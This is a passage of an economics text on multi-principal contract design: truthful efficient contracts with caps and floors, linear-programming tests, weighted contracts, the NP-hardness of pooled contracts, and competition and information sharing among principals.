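- **Efficiency.** The payments add up to w(o) plus an amount that does not depend on the outcome. The contractor therefore makes the same choice as under w, which is a*(b).
- **Truthfulness.** Client i's expected payment is M_i(b), so h_i equals H_i, which depends only on the others' reports. The contract therefore belongs to the truthful family.
- **Limited liability.** No payment is negative, because x_i·k is at most M_i(b) and w(o) is at least zero.
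- **Individual rationality.** No client pays more than her cap on average.

The proof also shows why it doesn't matter whether limited liability applies to each client's payment or only to the total. Proving that the condition is necessary requires only that the total is never negative, and in the contract we built to prove that it is sufficient, no client's payment is ever negative.

For the three clients, the floor is 1 and the caps add up to 30. With equal shares, each client pays 10 − 1/3 = 9.67 after outcome 1 and 4/9 more, or 10.11, after outcome 2. The contractor receives 29 after outcome 1 and 30.33 after outcome 2. His average payment is 30, out of a total expected value of 36.75, and he nets 29 after his cost. The clients net 2.5, 3.5 and 0.75.

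The condition must hold for all possible reports, and here it does. A client's externality cannot be negative, so each cap is at least 10, and the floor is never above 1.

### Why minimum values matter

The condition also explains why the careful worker's setting had no truthful contract. His single client might value every outcome at zero. Careful work costs the worker 1, so her cap for it is 0 − (−1) = 1, which is below the floor of 2. If everyone knew she valued each outcome at 1 or more, the cap would rise to 2 and the contract would exist.

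Adding clients can make the condition harder or easier to meet. Suppose there are n clients, with n at least 2, and each values both outcomes at ℓ or more, with no upper limit. If several of them want careful work badly enough, each one's externality is zero, because the others would want it without her. The caps then add up to nℓ, and the condition requires ℓ to be at least 2/n. If ℓ is zero, the caps can all be zero, and adding clients doesn't help. If ℓ is positive, however small, enough clients can cover the floor. With 20 clients, an ℓ of 0.1 is enough.

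A client's minimum value need not be positive for any outcome. Suppose the worker has one client, who values failure at x and success at 4 − x, where x is between 0 and 4. She might value either outcome at zero, but careless work is always worth 2 to her on average, so the highest welfare is never below 2. Her cap for careful work is therefore 3, which covers the floor. If she values success at 4, she pays 1 after failure and 3 after success, and nets 1.

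### Computing the payments

In that last example the least favourable values are not obvious, because lowering one value raises the other. The general method finds them with a linear program. For client i, it chooses a possible set of values v_i and a number h so as to

minimise h

subject to W_a(b_(−i), v_i) ≤ h for every action a.

The constraints keep h at or above the highest welfare, so minimising h gives the lowest value that the highest welfare can take, which is H_i. The program has m + 1 variables and one constraint per action, plus any constraints that describe the range of the client's values.

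A second linear program, with m variables and q − 1 incentive constraints, finds the floor k and the cheapest contract w. Alon and colleagues use a third, with one variable per client, to find the shares, although the proportional shares above would also work. Computing the payments for one set of reports therefore takes at most n + 2 linear programs.

### Testing every possible set of reports

A platform cannot check every possible combination of clients' reports in advance to verify that its rule will always work. There are infinitely many combinations, and even if each of 100 clients had only five possible sets of values, there would be 5^100.

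Alon and colleagues group the reports by the action that they make efficient. Within each group the floor k(a) is fixed, so only the reports with the smallest total cap matter. For each action a, one program finds them. It chooses all the clients' reports b, a least favourable set of values v_i for each client, and a number h_i for each client, so as to

minimise Σ_i [h_i − W_a(b_(−i))]

subject to W_a′(b_(−i), v_i) ≤ h_i for every client i and every action a′,

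with b limited to reports that make a efficient. That limit adds q − 1 linear constraints, since the welfare of a must be at least that of every other action. The contract exists if, for every action, the result is at least k(a).

The problem stays linear for two reasons. Once the action is fixed, each W_a is a weighted sum of the reports. Finding the worst reports and finding the least favourable values, on which the cap depends, are both minimisations, so a single program can do both. Reports that make two actions equally good need a small technical adjustment, because they belong to only one group.

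The program has 2nm + n variables and nq + q − 1 constraints, not counting those that describe the ranges of values. For the three clients, that is 15 variables. For 100 clients, 10 actions and 100 outcomes, it is 20,100 variables and 1,009 constraints, which ordinary software can handle. The test solves this program and the program for the floor once per action, or 2q linear programs in all. Their size is polynomial in n, q and m, so the test runs in polynomial time. The payments can also be computed in polynomial time.

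### Who gets the money

The algorithm's contract always charges every client exactly her cap, so it gives the contractor the most he can get from any truthful, efficient and individually rational contract. Client i keeps only the amount by which her actual values raise the highest welfare above H_i. For client 1 that is 35.75 − 33.25 = 2.5. Like the supplier's information rent, this amount compensates her for her private information.

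If everyone knew the clients' values, the clients would keep nothing. Each client's range of values would be a single point, so her cap would equal her whole expected value. The contractor would receive 36.75 on average and net the full 35.75.

In their 2021 version, Alon and colleagues described this case differently. They said that when the values are public, the algorithm favours the principals because it charges only the minimum needed to motivate the agent, unlike a contract under which each principal pays her full value for whatever outcome occurs. But by their own payment formula, each principal pays the same on average under both contracts, and only the way her payments vary with the outcome differs.

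The example has a contract that favours the clients. The platform can give each client a fixed discount, because subtracting a constant from h_i changes neither her incentive to tell the truth nor the contractor's choice. The discounts must leave enough to cover the floor for every set of reports, and must not exceed any client's cap. The testing program shows that the caps in the example always exceed the floor by at least 29, so the platform can take 9.67 off each client's payment. Each then pays nothing after outcome 1 and 0.44 after outcome 2, or 1/3 on average. The contractor receives 1 on average, just enough to cover his cost.

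Whether clients benefit from the platform can depend on the discount. Suppose each of the three values the outcomes at (11, 12). Thorough work is efficient, with welfare of 34.25 against 33 for standard work. With pay-your-bid contracts and no minimum offer, there is an equilibrium in which nobody offers anything, because a client who paid for thorough work by herself would spend 1 on average to gain 0.75. The contractor then does standard work, and each client nets 11. Under the algorithm's contract without the discount, the contractor does thorough work, but each client pays 10 and nets only 1.75. With the discount she pays 1/3 and nets 11.42, more than the 11 she gets when nobody offers anything.

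### Estimating one client's values from the others'

Alon and colleagues also propose a contract with an explicit formula, which they call a weighted contract. It estimates each client's values from the other clients' reports. It always satisfies limited liability but protects the clients only in some settings.

The estimates come from a correlation graph, a network in which each client gives weights between 0 and 1 to the others and none to herself. The weights that the others give to any one client must add up to 1. The platform first subtracts from each report its lowest entry, which turns the three reports into (0, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 1). Client i's estimate g_i is the weighted sum of the other clients' reduced reports. She then pays

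t_i(b, o) = max_a W_a(b_(−i), g_i) − W_a*(b)(b_(−i), g_i) + g_i(o).

The first term is the highest welfare when her estimate replaces her report, so it is at least as large as the second. Neither their difference nor g_i(o) can be negative, so the contractor never owes anything. Each reduced report enters the estimates with a total weight of 1, so the estimates add up to the clients' total reported value minus a constant. The contractor therefore compares the actions as though he received that value himself, and he still takes the efficient one.

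If each of the three clients gives each of the other two a weight of 1/2, the estimates are (0, 1.5), (0, 1.5) and (0, 2). Replacing a report with its estimate does not change the best action, so the first two terms cancel and each client pays her estimate. The next table compares the average results of the three contracts.

| | Full caps | Weighted | Caps minus discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 pays | 10 | 1.125 | 0.33 |
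| Client 2 pays | 10 | 1.125 | 0.33 |
| Client 3 pays | 10 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Clients net in total | 6.75 | 33 | 35.75 |
| Contractor nets | 29 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Welfare | 35.75 | 35.75 | 35.75 |

A weighted contract is individually rational exactly when replacing any client's report with her estimate never raises the highest welfare. This holds whenever every value lies between ℓ and u, u − ℓ is at most ℓ, and the weights that each client gives also add up to 1. Every entry in a reduced report is then at most u − ℓ, so no estimate exceeds ℓ, while every actual value is at least ℓ. The three clients meet this condition because their values lie between 10 and 15, and 15 − 10 = 5 is less than 10.

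In the paper's graph for the example, client 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3. The general argument does not cover this case, but client 1 is still safe because her estimate can be at most 1.3 × 5 = 6.5.

Alon and colleagues prove that a suitable graph also exists when all the principals expect the same value from each action. They note that pay-your-bid contracts do well in that case too, because the efficient action never changes.

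If the clients are too different, a weighted contract can be very unfair. Suppose the worker who can be careful has one client who values success at 3 and another who values nothing. Each can only estimate the other's values, so under the formula the second client pays 3 for a success that is worth nothing to her. A weighted contract also needs at least two clients. The algorithm works without either condition, and finds a contract with both protections whenever one exists.

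### What the platform has to know

The test takes the contractor's costs and probabilities as given, and the cheapest contract leaves no margin for error. If thorough work actually cost him 1.2, an extra 4/3 for outcome 2 would bring him only 1 on average, so he would do standard work and the clients would still pay him 29.

When the caps are well above the floor, the platform can use some of the difference to make the contract more robust by letting each client's payment vary with the outcome as much as her reported value does. The contractor then gets 5 more for outcome 2 than for outcome 1, so he does thorough work whenever it costs him less than 3.75, which is exactly when it is efficient. The clients' average charges still depend on the platform's estimate of his cost.

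The platform also has to collect everyone's reports. Each client's charge depends on the other clients' reports, so she must either see those reports or trust the platform to calculate the charge correctly. A platform that earned a commission on the contractor's pay would have a reason to keep the charges at their caps.

The test is exact only if the ranges of possible values are convex, since otherwise there may be truthful contracts outside the family. For example, the client who valued success at either 0 or 5 would have a cap for careful work of 1, below the floor of 2, but a contract with both protections exists.

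The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of an input that lists every outcome. Bhaskar and colleagues showed in a related model that when there are too many outcomes to list, even cooperating principals can face an NP-hard problem.

### Settings that fail the test

When the test fails, the algorithm returns no contract, even if the caps fall only slightly short of the floor for a few unlikely reports. The previous section showed how much welfare a contract with both protections can still guarantee when there is one client. Alon and colleagues left this question open for several clients.

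Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026), in *BROCADE*, studied a related problem with several principals and several workers. Each worker chooses whether to make an effort, and their choices together determine the probability that a single project succeeds. Each principal privately knows what success is worth to her, and a platform can exclude principals from the benefit. The measure of a contract is the total value of success to the admitted principals times the probability of success, without subtracting the workers' costs.

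If outside money is available, Shi and colleagues' truthful contract always achieves at least a constant fraction of the best result possible with a budget equal to the principals' total value. If the principals' payments have to cover the workers' pay, no deterministic truthful contract can guarantee any fixed fraction, even of the best result possible with a budget equal to the largest value any one principal has.

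The proof uses two workers and, in effect, one principal. To illustrate, suppose the first worker adds 0.1 to the probability of success at a cost of 1, so he must be paid 10 on success. The second adds 0.9 at a cost of 90, so he must be paid 100. A principal who values success at 10 can afford only the first worker and makes no profit. If she values it at 100, she can afford the second, but again makes no profit. If she reported 10 instead, she would get the first worker and an expected profit of 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 9. A truthful contract that hires the first worker when her value is 10 therefore cannot hire the second when it is 100, and it reaches an expected value of 10 when 90 is possible.

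This is the same temptation to understate that ruled out the contract for the careful worker, but we can conclude less from it about welfare. The second worker produces an expected value of 90 at a cost of 90, so hiring him adds nothing to welfare, while hiring the first worker adds 9. The truthful contract in this example picks the efficient worker.

Shi and colleagues also found a positive result for randomized contracts. The platform splits the principals into two groups at random and uses one group's reports to set a toll for the other. The toll funds the workers' budget. Every principal does best to tell the truth however the split turns out, and the contract needs no outside money. It guarantees a fraction of the best result possible with a smaller budget, a quarter of the most that a single price could raise from two or more principals. That fraction falls only with the logarithm of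 the number of principals and does not depend on the number of workers.

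## Many jobs under one pooled contract: where the optimum is NP-hard to compute

The test in the previous section needs a list of every outcome, which soon becomes too long if each principal has a separate job. Bhaskar and colleagues studied this case. One agent does a job for each of k principals and chooses an action for each job. His costs add up across the jobs, and the results of different jobs are independent. The principals share their results and write a single contract that maximises their joint profit, which is the total expected value minus the agent's expected pay. The agent is risk-neutral and never has to pay them.

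### Paying only for a double success

In the single-principal instance from the first section, the easy action succeeds with probability 1/3 at no cost, and the hard action succeeds with probability 1/2 at a cost of 1/18. The principal keeps 1/3, so two principals who each have one such job and contract separately together keep 2/3. If they pool, they can pay the agent 4/5 when both jobs succeed and nothing otherwise.

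| The agent works hard on | Chance that both succeed | Expected pay | Cost | Agent nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs | 1/4 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| One job | 1/6 | 0.133 | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| Neither job | 1/9 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.089 |

The agent is willing to work hard on both jobs. They yield 1 on average and he receives 1/5, so the principals keep 4/5.

Pooling is cheaper because two successes are better evidence of effort than one. Let φ be the agent's chance of earning the payment if he takes the easy way on every job, divided by his chance if he does what the principals want. If the work costs him C and his expected pay is P, he can expect φP without doing it. He works only if P − C ≥ φP, so P must be at least C/(1 − φ). With one job, φ is 2/3 and the minimum P is 1/6, while with two, φ is 4/9 and the minimum P is 1/5, or 1/10 per job.

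Pooling can also make it worthwhile to induce an efficient action that separate principals would give up. When the hard action costs 1/12, a principal contracting alone pays nothing and settles for the easy action. Two principals who pool can instead pay 1.2 for a double success, or 0.3 on average, and together keep 0.7 instead of 0.667. The agent nets 0.133 instead of nothing, and welfare rises from 0.667 to 0.833.

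With k copies of the original job, φ falls to (2/3)^k. The table shows the cheapest contract that pays only if every job succeeds and gets the agent to work hard on all of them.

| Jobs | Average pay per job | Profit per job | Payment if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.431 | 4.43 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.443 | 579 |

The highest possible welfare is 0.444 per job, so ten principals keep almost all of it. But they must promise a payment of 579, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of having to make it, for jobs worth at most 10 altogether. The model limits the agent's liability but not the principals', so they can promise more than they could pay.

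### How much pooling can gain

A less extreme contract works when there are very many jobs. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that, for any job, the principals' share of the highest possible welfare approaches 1 as the number of copies of that job grows. Their contract pays a fixed sum, slightly more than the total cost of efficient work, if the share of jobs with each outcome is close to the probability of that outcome under efficient work. An agent who works efficiently on every job almost certainly passes this test, and one who strays far from efficient work almost certainly fails. He can still shirk on a few jobs without being caught, which accounts for most of the principals' loss.

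The guarantee is weak unless there are many copies of the job. For the job in the tables, the bound in the proof guarantees the principals 89 per cent of the highest welfare with 10,000 copies, but only 8 per cent with 100. The fixed sum for 10,000 copies is about 556, which is reasonable for jobs that together yield 5,000 on average. The result also covers a mixture of different jobs if each kind occurs often enough.

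Two jobs are sometimes enough. Suppose a success is worth 1, hard work always succeeds at a cost of 0.8, and idleness succeeds one time in ten. A single principal has to pay 0.89 for a success and keeps 0.11 of the 0.2 in welfare. Two principals who together pay 1.62 only if both jobs succeed keep 0.384 of the 0.4 in welfare. Their gain comes from the agent, whose net income from the two jobs falls from 0.178 to 0.016. Bhaskar and colleagues extended this example to q actions and found that two principals can gain a factor of almost q by pooling. The gain cannot exceed a factor of q, because a single principal can always keep at least 1/q of the highest welfare and pooled principals can keep at most all of it.

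Principals may not want their payments to depend heavily on how other principals' jobs turn out. If each payment depends only on the principal's own job, pooling gains nothing. Pooling also gains nothing when contracts are linear, because a share of the total value equals the sum of the same share of each job's value. Bhaskar and colleagues also studied contracts between separate and fully pooled ones, and found that the gain depends on how one measures the distance from separate contracts.

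Suppose first that the pooled payment may differ from a sum of separate payments by at most a fixed amount d. If the principals would earn S in total with separate contracts, their joint profit is then at most (√S + √(2d))² + d. For the two original jobs, S is 2/3, so with d = 0.001 the joint profit is at most 0.743, compared with 0.8 without a limit. Because d is an absolute amount, this bound is of little use when S is tiny.

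If the pooled payment may instead differ by a factor of d, the principals can keep nearly the whole gain. They must pay something for a single success, but it can be less than half of what they pay for two. With d = 2, the proof needs 36 actions to reach a gain close to q, and with a limit of 10 per cent it needs more than a thousand. In these instances the payments are almost as large as the value of the jobs, so profit is a small fraction of that value and a small percentage change in pay has a large effect on it.

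### Identical jobs

A hundred jobs with two outcomes each have more than 10^30 joint outcomes, so a linear program with one payment for each joint outcome is too large to solve. If the jobs are identical, only the number of successes matters, and Bhaskar and colleagues used this to shrink the program.

Suppose the principals want hard work on 50 particular jobs and easy work on the other 50. If a contract achieves this, swapping the roles of jobs within each group gives another contract that works equally well and costs the same on average. The average of all these swapped contracts also works equally well at the same average cost, and its payments depend only on the number of successes in each group. Each number can be anything from 0 to 50, so there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 payments. There are also fewer deviations to check, because only the number of jobs in each group on which the agent deviates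 matters. The principals can ask for hard work on any number of jobs from 0 to 100, so solving 101 linear programs of at most this size finds the optimal contract.

The running time is polynomial in the number of jobs, but the exponent rises with the number of actions and outcomes per job. With three of each, the largest program for 100 jobs has about 223 million payments. Bhaskar and colleagues expect a similar method to work when the jobs are of only a few different kinds.

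### From products of numbers to profits

When all the jobs differ, computing the best joint profit is NP-hard, even if each job has only three actions and three outcomes. The proof uses Subset Product, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any subset of some given whole numbers multiplies to exactly a target V. Bhaskar and colleagues showed how to turn any instance of this problem into a set of jobs whose best joint profit determines the answer, so a fast algorithm for the profit would also solve Subset Product quickly.

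Each number w_i becomes one job.

| Action | Chance of outcome X | Chance of outcome Y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave w_i out | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Include w_i | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Idle | 1/(16w_i) | 1/16 | 0 |

In the remaining cases the job yields a third outcome, which is worth nothing. X and Y are worth so much that the principals always want the agent to work on every job. His choices then determine a subset of the numbers, those he includes.

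**The pay depends on the product.** To get a particular subset, the principals pay only if every job has the outcome that goes with it, X for the numbers left out and Y for those included. Idling gives X with 1/(8w_i) times the probability that working does, and Y with 1/8 times the probability. Over all k jobs these ratios multiply to

φ = w/(8^k W),

where w is the product of the included numbers and W is the product of all the numbers. The work costs k, so by the rule for pooled pay the principals must pay at least k/(1 − φ) on average. This amount is also enough. If the agent switches between including and leaving out a number, he can never earn the payment. If he idles on some jobs, he saves 1 on each but cuts his chance of the payment at least eightfold each time, and only idling on all of them leaves him as well off. A subset with a larger product is therefore more expensive to get.

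**The value depends on the product too.** X is worth 2M and Y is worth 2(M + g log w_i), where M and g are constants. Each job has its intended outcome half the time, so leaving out a number yields M on average and including it yields M + g log w_i. Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so the joint profit is

kM + g log w − k/(1 − w/(8^k W)).

As w grows, the logarithm rises more and more slowly and the pay rises faster and faster, so the profit has a single peak. Choosing g correctly puts that peak at w = V. The best joint profit then equals the peak value if some subset multiplies to V, and is lower otherwise.

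With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 6, the amounts that vary with the subset are as follows, in thousandths.

| Included | Product | Extra value | Pay above 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 2.10 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| 2 and 5 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| All three | 30 | 3.99 | 5.87 | −1.88 |

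Logarithms are irrational, so a computer has to round them. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that every other product is at least g/(2W²) below the peak, and that the number of digits needed to detect a gap that small grows only polynomially.

### Profit is hard to maximise, but welfare is not

The best contract is NP-hard to compute even though the principals cooperate and the contract is short, paying for only one joint outcome.

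Maximising welfare is easy. Total welfare is the sum of the welfare from each job, so one can pick the best action for each job separately. In the example, both kinds of work cost 1 and including a number always yields more, so it is efficient to include all three. It is also easy to find a contract that achieves this, since each principal can pay the agent the full value of her outcome. The principals' joint profit cannot be maximised one job at a time, because the pay depends on a ratio that multiplies across all the jobs.

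The theorem also concerns only the exact optimum. In the example, the principals' joint profit is about 15.1, and choosing the worst subset instead of the best lowers it by about 0.02 per cent. Bhaskar and colleagues' proof does not rule out a fast algorithm that comes close to the best profit for every set of jobs.

### One principal with many products

With a single principal, approximating the optimal contract can also be hard. The first section described a company that hires an agent to sell many products, a problem for which Dütting and colleagues proved NP-hardness results in *The Complexity of Contracts*. Their proofs show where the difficulty arises.

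The cheapest way to get a given level of effort is to reward a set of sales that is much less likely under the other levels. If there is only one other level, the company can compare the two one item at a time, because the probability of a set is the product of one factor for each item. With two other levels, it has to compare the probability under the desired level with a weighted average of the probabilities under the other two. That average does not split into one factor per item, and finding the set that best distinguishes the desired level becomes NP-hard.

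When the number of actions can grow, the hardness comes from a logic problem. Take a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three statements is true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Dütting and colleagues create a product for each letter and a free action for each condition. Under the free action for this example, A and C never sell, B always sells, and every other product sells half the time. The set of products sold represents the letters that are true, so a free action can produce a set only if that choice of true letters violates its condition. There is also a costly action, under which every product sells half the time.

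If some choice satisfies every condition, no lazy action can lead to the corresponding set of sales, so the company can pay only for that set and keep all the welfare. If no choice satisfies much more than 7/8 of the conditions, the lazy actions on average produce every set almost as often as the costly action does, so these sales are almost no evidence of effort. The company has to rely on one other product, which resembles the job that cost 0.8 above, and it keeps only a fraction of the welfare. Telling the two kinds of list apart is NP-hard, so guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best profit is also NP-hard.

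The first section's algorithm for a fixed number of actions relies on the agent tolerating actions up to δ worse than its best one, on a scale where no action is worth more than 1 on average. The company can adjust the resulting contract for an agent with no such tolerance and still get at least 1 − √δ times its original payoff, minus (√δ − δ). If δ is 0.01, the company gets at least 90 per cent of its original payoff, minus 0.09.

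With any number of actions, a linear contract can secure a constant fraction of the highest welfare, and this fraction depends only on the tolerance δ. But if δ is 1/400 or less, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 65 per cent of the exact optimum.

### Computing an equilibrium between rivals

When the agent is risk-neutral, linear programs can compute the equilibria between Bernheim and Whinston's principals, but this method fails if no principal may charge the agent. One then has to find contracts that are each a best reply to the others.

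Even without a rival, the principal in the first section's instance is indifferent between paying nothing and paying 1/3 for success. If she pays 1/6, the agent still takes the easy action and she keeps 0.278 instead of 0.333. Her best replies therefore do not form a convex set, but the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists require one. A small change in a rival's offer can also make her jump from one contract to the other, so a procedure that adjusts each offer in turn may never converge. The linear contracts in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* avoid the problem under special assumptions about costs.

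The problem is also easier if the agent can work for only one principal, like an executive choosing between rival firms. The rival's contract matters to a principal only through one number, the utility it offers the agent. Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido (2026) study this case with two principals in *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent*. For each principal, they consider the highest profit she can make while giving the agent utility R. This profit falls as R rises, and the value of R where it turns negative is the most utility she can offer without a loss.

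In equilibrium both offers must give the agent the same utility, R, because a principal who offered more could cut her payments and still hire him. R must lie between the two principals' break-even points, and the principal with the higher one hires him. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral, payments are unrestricted, and the principals could make 10 and 6 if they left him with nothing. Then any R from 6 to 10 is possible in equilibrium, and the first principal hires him and keeps 10 − R. When R is above 6, the second principal would lose money if he accepted her offer, so she makes it only because he never accepts.

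The agent must therefore break ties in favour of the first principal. If he tossed a coin, there would be no equilibrium, because she would want to outbid her rival by as little as possible, and there is no smallest amount by which she could do so. An equilibrium can also fail to exist if both profits jump from positive to negative at the same R without ever being zero. Briceño-Arias and colleagues consider this unlikely.

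Their algorithms look for the two break-even points. One repeatedly halves an interval that contains a break-even point, and needs 17 steps to narrow an interval of length 100 to 0.001. The other is Newton's method, which uses the slope of the profit function to estimate where profit reaches zero. It is usually faster but needs a smooth profit function.

Every step requires solving an ordinary single-principal problem, which is difficult when effort is continuous. The principal chooses a contract to maximise her profit, but for each contract the agent chooses his effort to maximise his own utility, and no general method solves all such nested problems. Briceño-Arias and colleagues use a technique that Renner and Schmedders published in 2015, which applies when the agent's expected utility is a ratio of polynomials in his effort. The condition that no other effort gives him higher utility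 then becomes the condition that a certain polynomial is never negative, which can be expressed using sums of squares. This leaves a single optimisation problem. If the agent is risk-neutral and payments are unrestricted, each principal's problem needs to be solved only once, because raising R lowers her profit by the same amount.

A common agent's effort depends on the whole of both contracts, so finding two break-even points would not give an equilibrium.

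### Rivals who share their results

*Information alliance in common agency* (Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) showed that two principals can reach the same result as the pooled contract for two jobs without an agreement between them, if they let each other see how their projects turned out. In the model, each principal owns an independent project, and the same risk-neutral agent works on both. The principals cannot contract with each other, and each can withhold her result but cannot falsify it.

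With the numbers from the two-job example, each principal pays the agent 1/3 for success on her own project if neither shares. If both share, there is an equilibrium in which each pays 2/5 when both projects succeed and nothing otherwise. Together they pay 4/5 for a double success, as cooperating principals would, and each keeps 0.4 on average instead of 0.333. If each principal hired her own agent, sharing would gain nothing, because it would make an agent's pay depend on a result he could not influence.

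A principal gains from sharing information but not from receiving it. Suppose only principal 1 shares. Principal 2 can then pay 2/3 when both projects succeed instead of 1/3 when her own does, at the same average cost of 1/6. This gives the agent a second reason to make principal 1's project succeed, so principal 1 can cut her payment for success from 1/3 to 1/9. Her average payment is then 1/18, which equals the agent's cost of working on her project, so she keeps all the welfare from it. The table shows the principals' profits, with principal 1's first.

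| | Principal 2 shares | Principal 2 does not share |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 shares | 0.4, 0.4 | up to 0.444, 0.333 |
| Principal 1 does not share | 0.333, up to 0.444 | 0.333, 0.333 |

Each principal does better by sharing information, whether or not the other shares, provided that the recipient uses it in a Pareto-optimal way, so that neither principal could do better without making the other worse off. Costa Lima and colleagues call sharing a dominant strategy only under this condition. If only principal 1 shares, principal 2 gains nothing from changing her payments, and if she leaves them alone, principal 1 gains nothing either.

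Sharing can even leave the principals worse off, because there is another equilibrium in which each principal pays only if her own project succeeds and the other fails. Success on one project then rules out a reward on the other, which weakens the agent's incentive to work on both. If hard work succeeded with probability 0.4, this would triple each principal's average payment compared with not sharing. If it succeeds at least half the time, as in the example, the principals earn the same profits as without sharing.

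Drug companies often use the same contract research organisation for separate clinical trials and share data from them. Costa Lima and colleagues warn that firms could use such exchanges to get the benefits of a merger without the scrutiny, and suggest that competition authorities watch for them.

The benefit of sharing depends on why motivating the agent is expensive. In the earlier two-task example with a risk-averse agent, each principal used the other's results to sell him insurance, and hiding those results restored the cooperative level of effort. A risk-neutral agent does not want insurance, and in this model he never owes a principal anything, so neither principal can charge him for the other's success.

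*Information Sharing in Common Agency* (Maier and Ottaviani, 2008) studies a risk-averse agent who works on one task that both principals value, like the professors' research assistant. Each principal has her own noisy measure of his effort and can keep it private or share it. Without sharing, principal i pays V_i/(1 + rcs_i²) per unit of her own measure, where s_i² is the variance of its noise. Her rate does not depend on her colleague's offer, because she cannot pay for results she does not see. Sharing gives both principals better information but also lets each free-ride on the other's incentives.

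Suppose c = 1, the professors value a unit of output at 1 in total, and rs_i² is 0.5 for professor 1 and 5 for professor 2, whose measure is much noisier. If they share their measures, welfare is 0.324 however that total value is split between them.

| Value to professor 1 | Value to professor 2 | Welfare without sharing | Welfare with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.203 | 0.324 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.324 |
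| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.328 | 0.324 |

Sharing helps a lot when the professor with the poor measure cares more about the work, because without it most of the incentive rests on bad information. It does slight harm when she cares somewhat less than her colleague. The better-informed professor then provides most of the incentive anyway, and effort falls from 0.542 to 0.524 once both can see everything. Maier and Ottaviani found that sharing helps again if the less informed principal hardly cares, since her measure would hardly be used without sharing. They also found that when principals choose whether to disclose, the equilibrium is the arrangement with the higher welfare.
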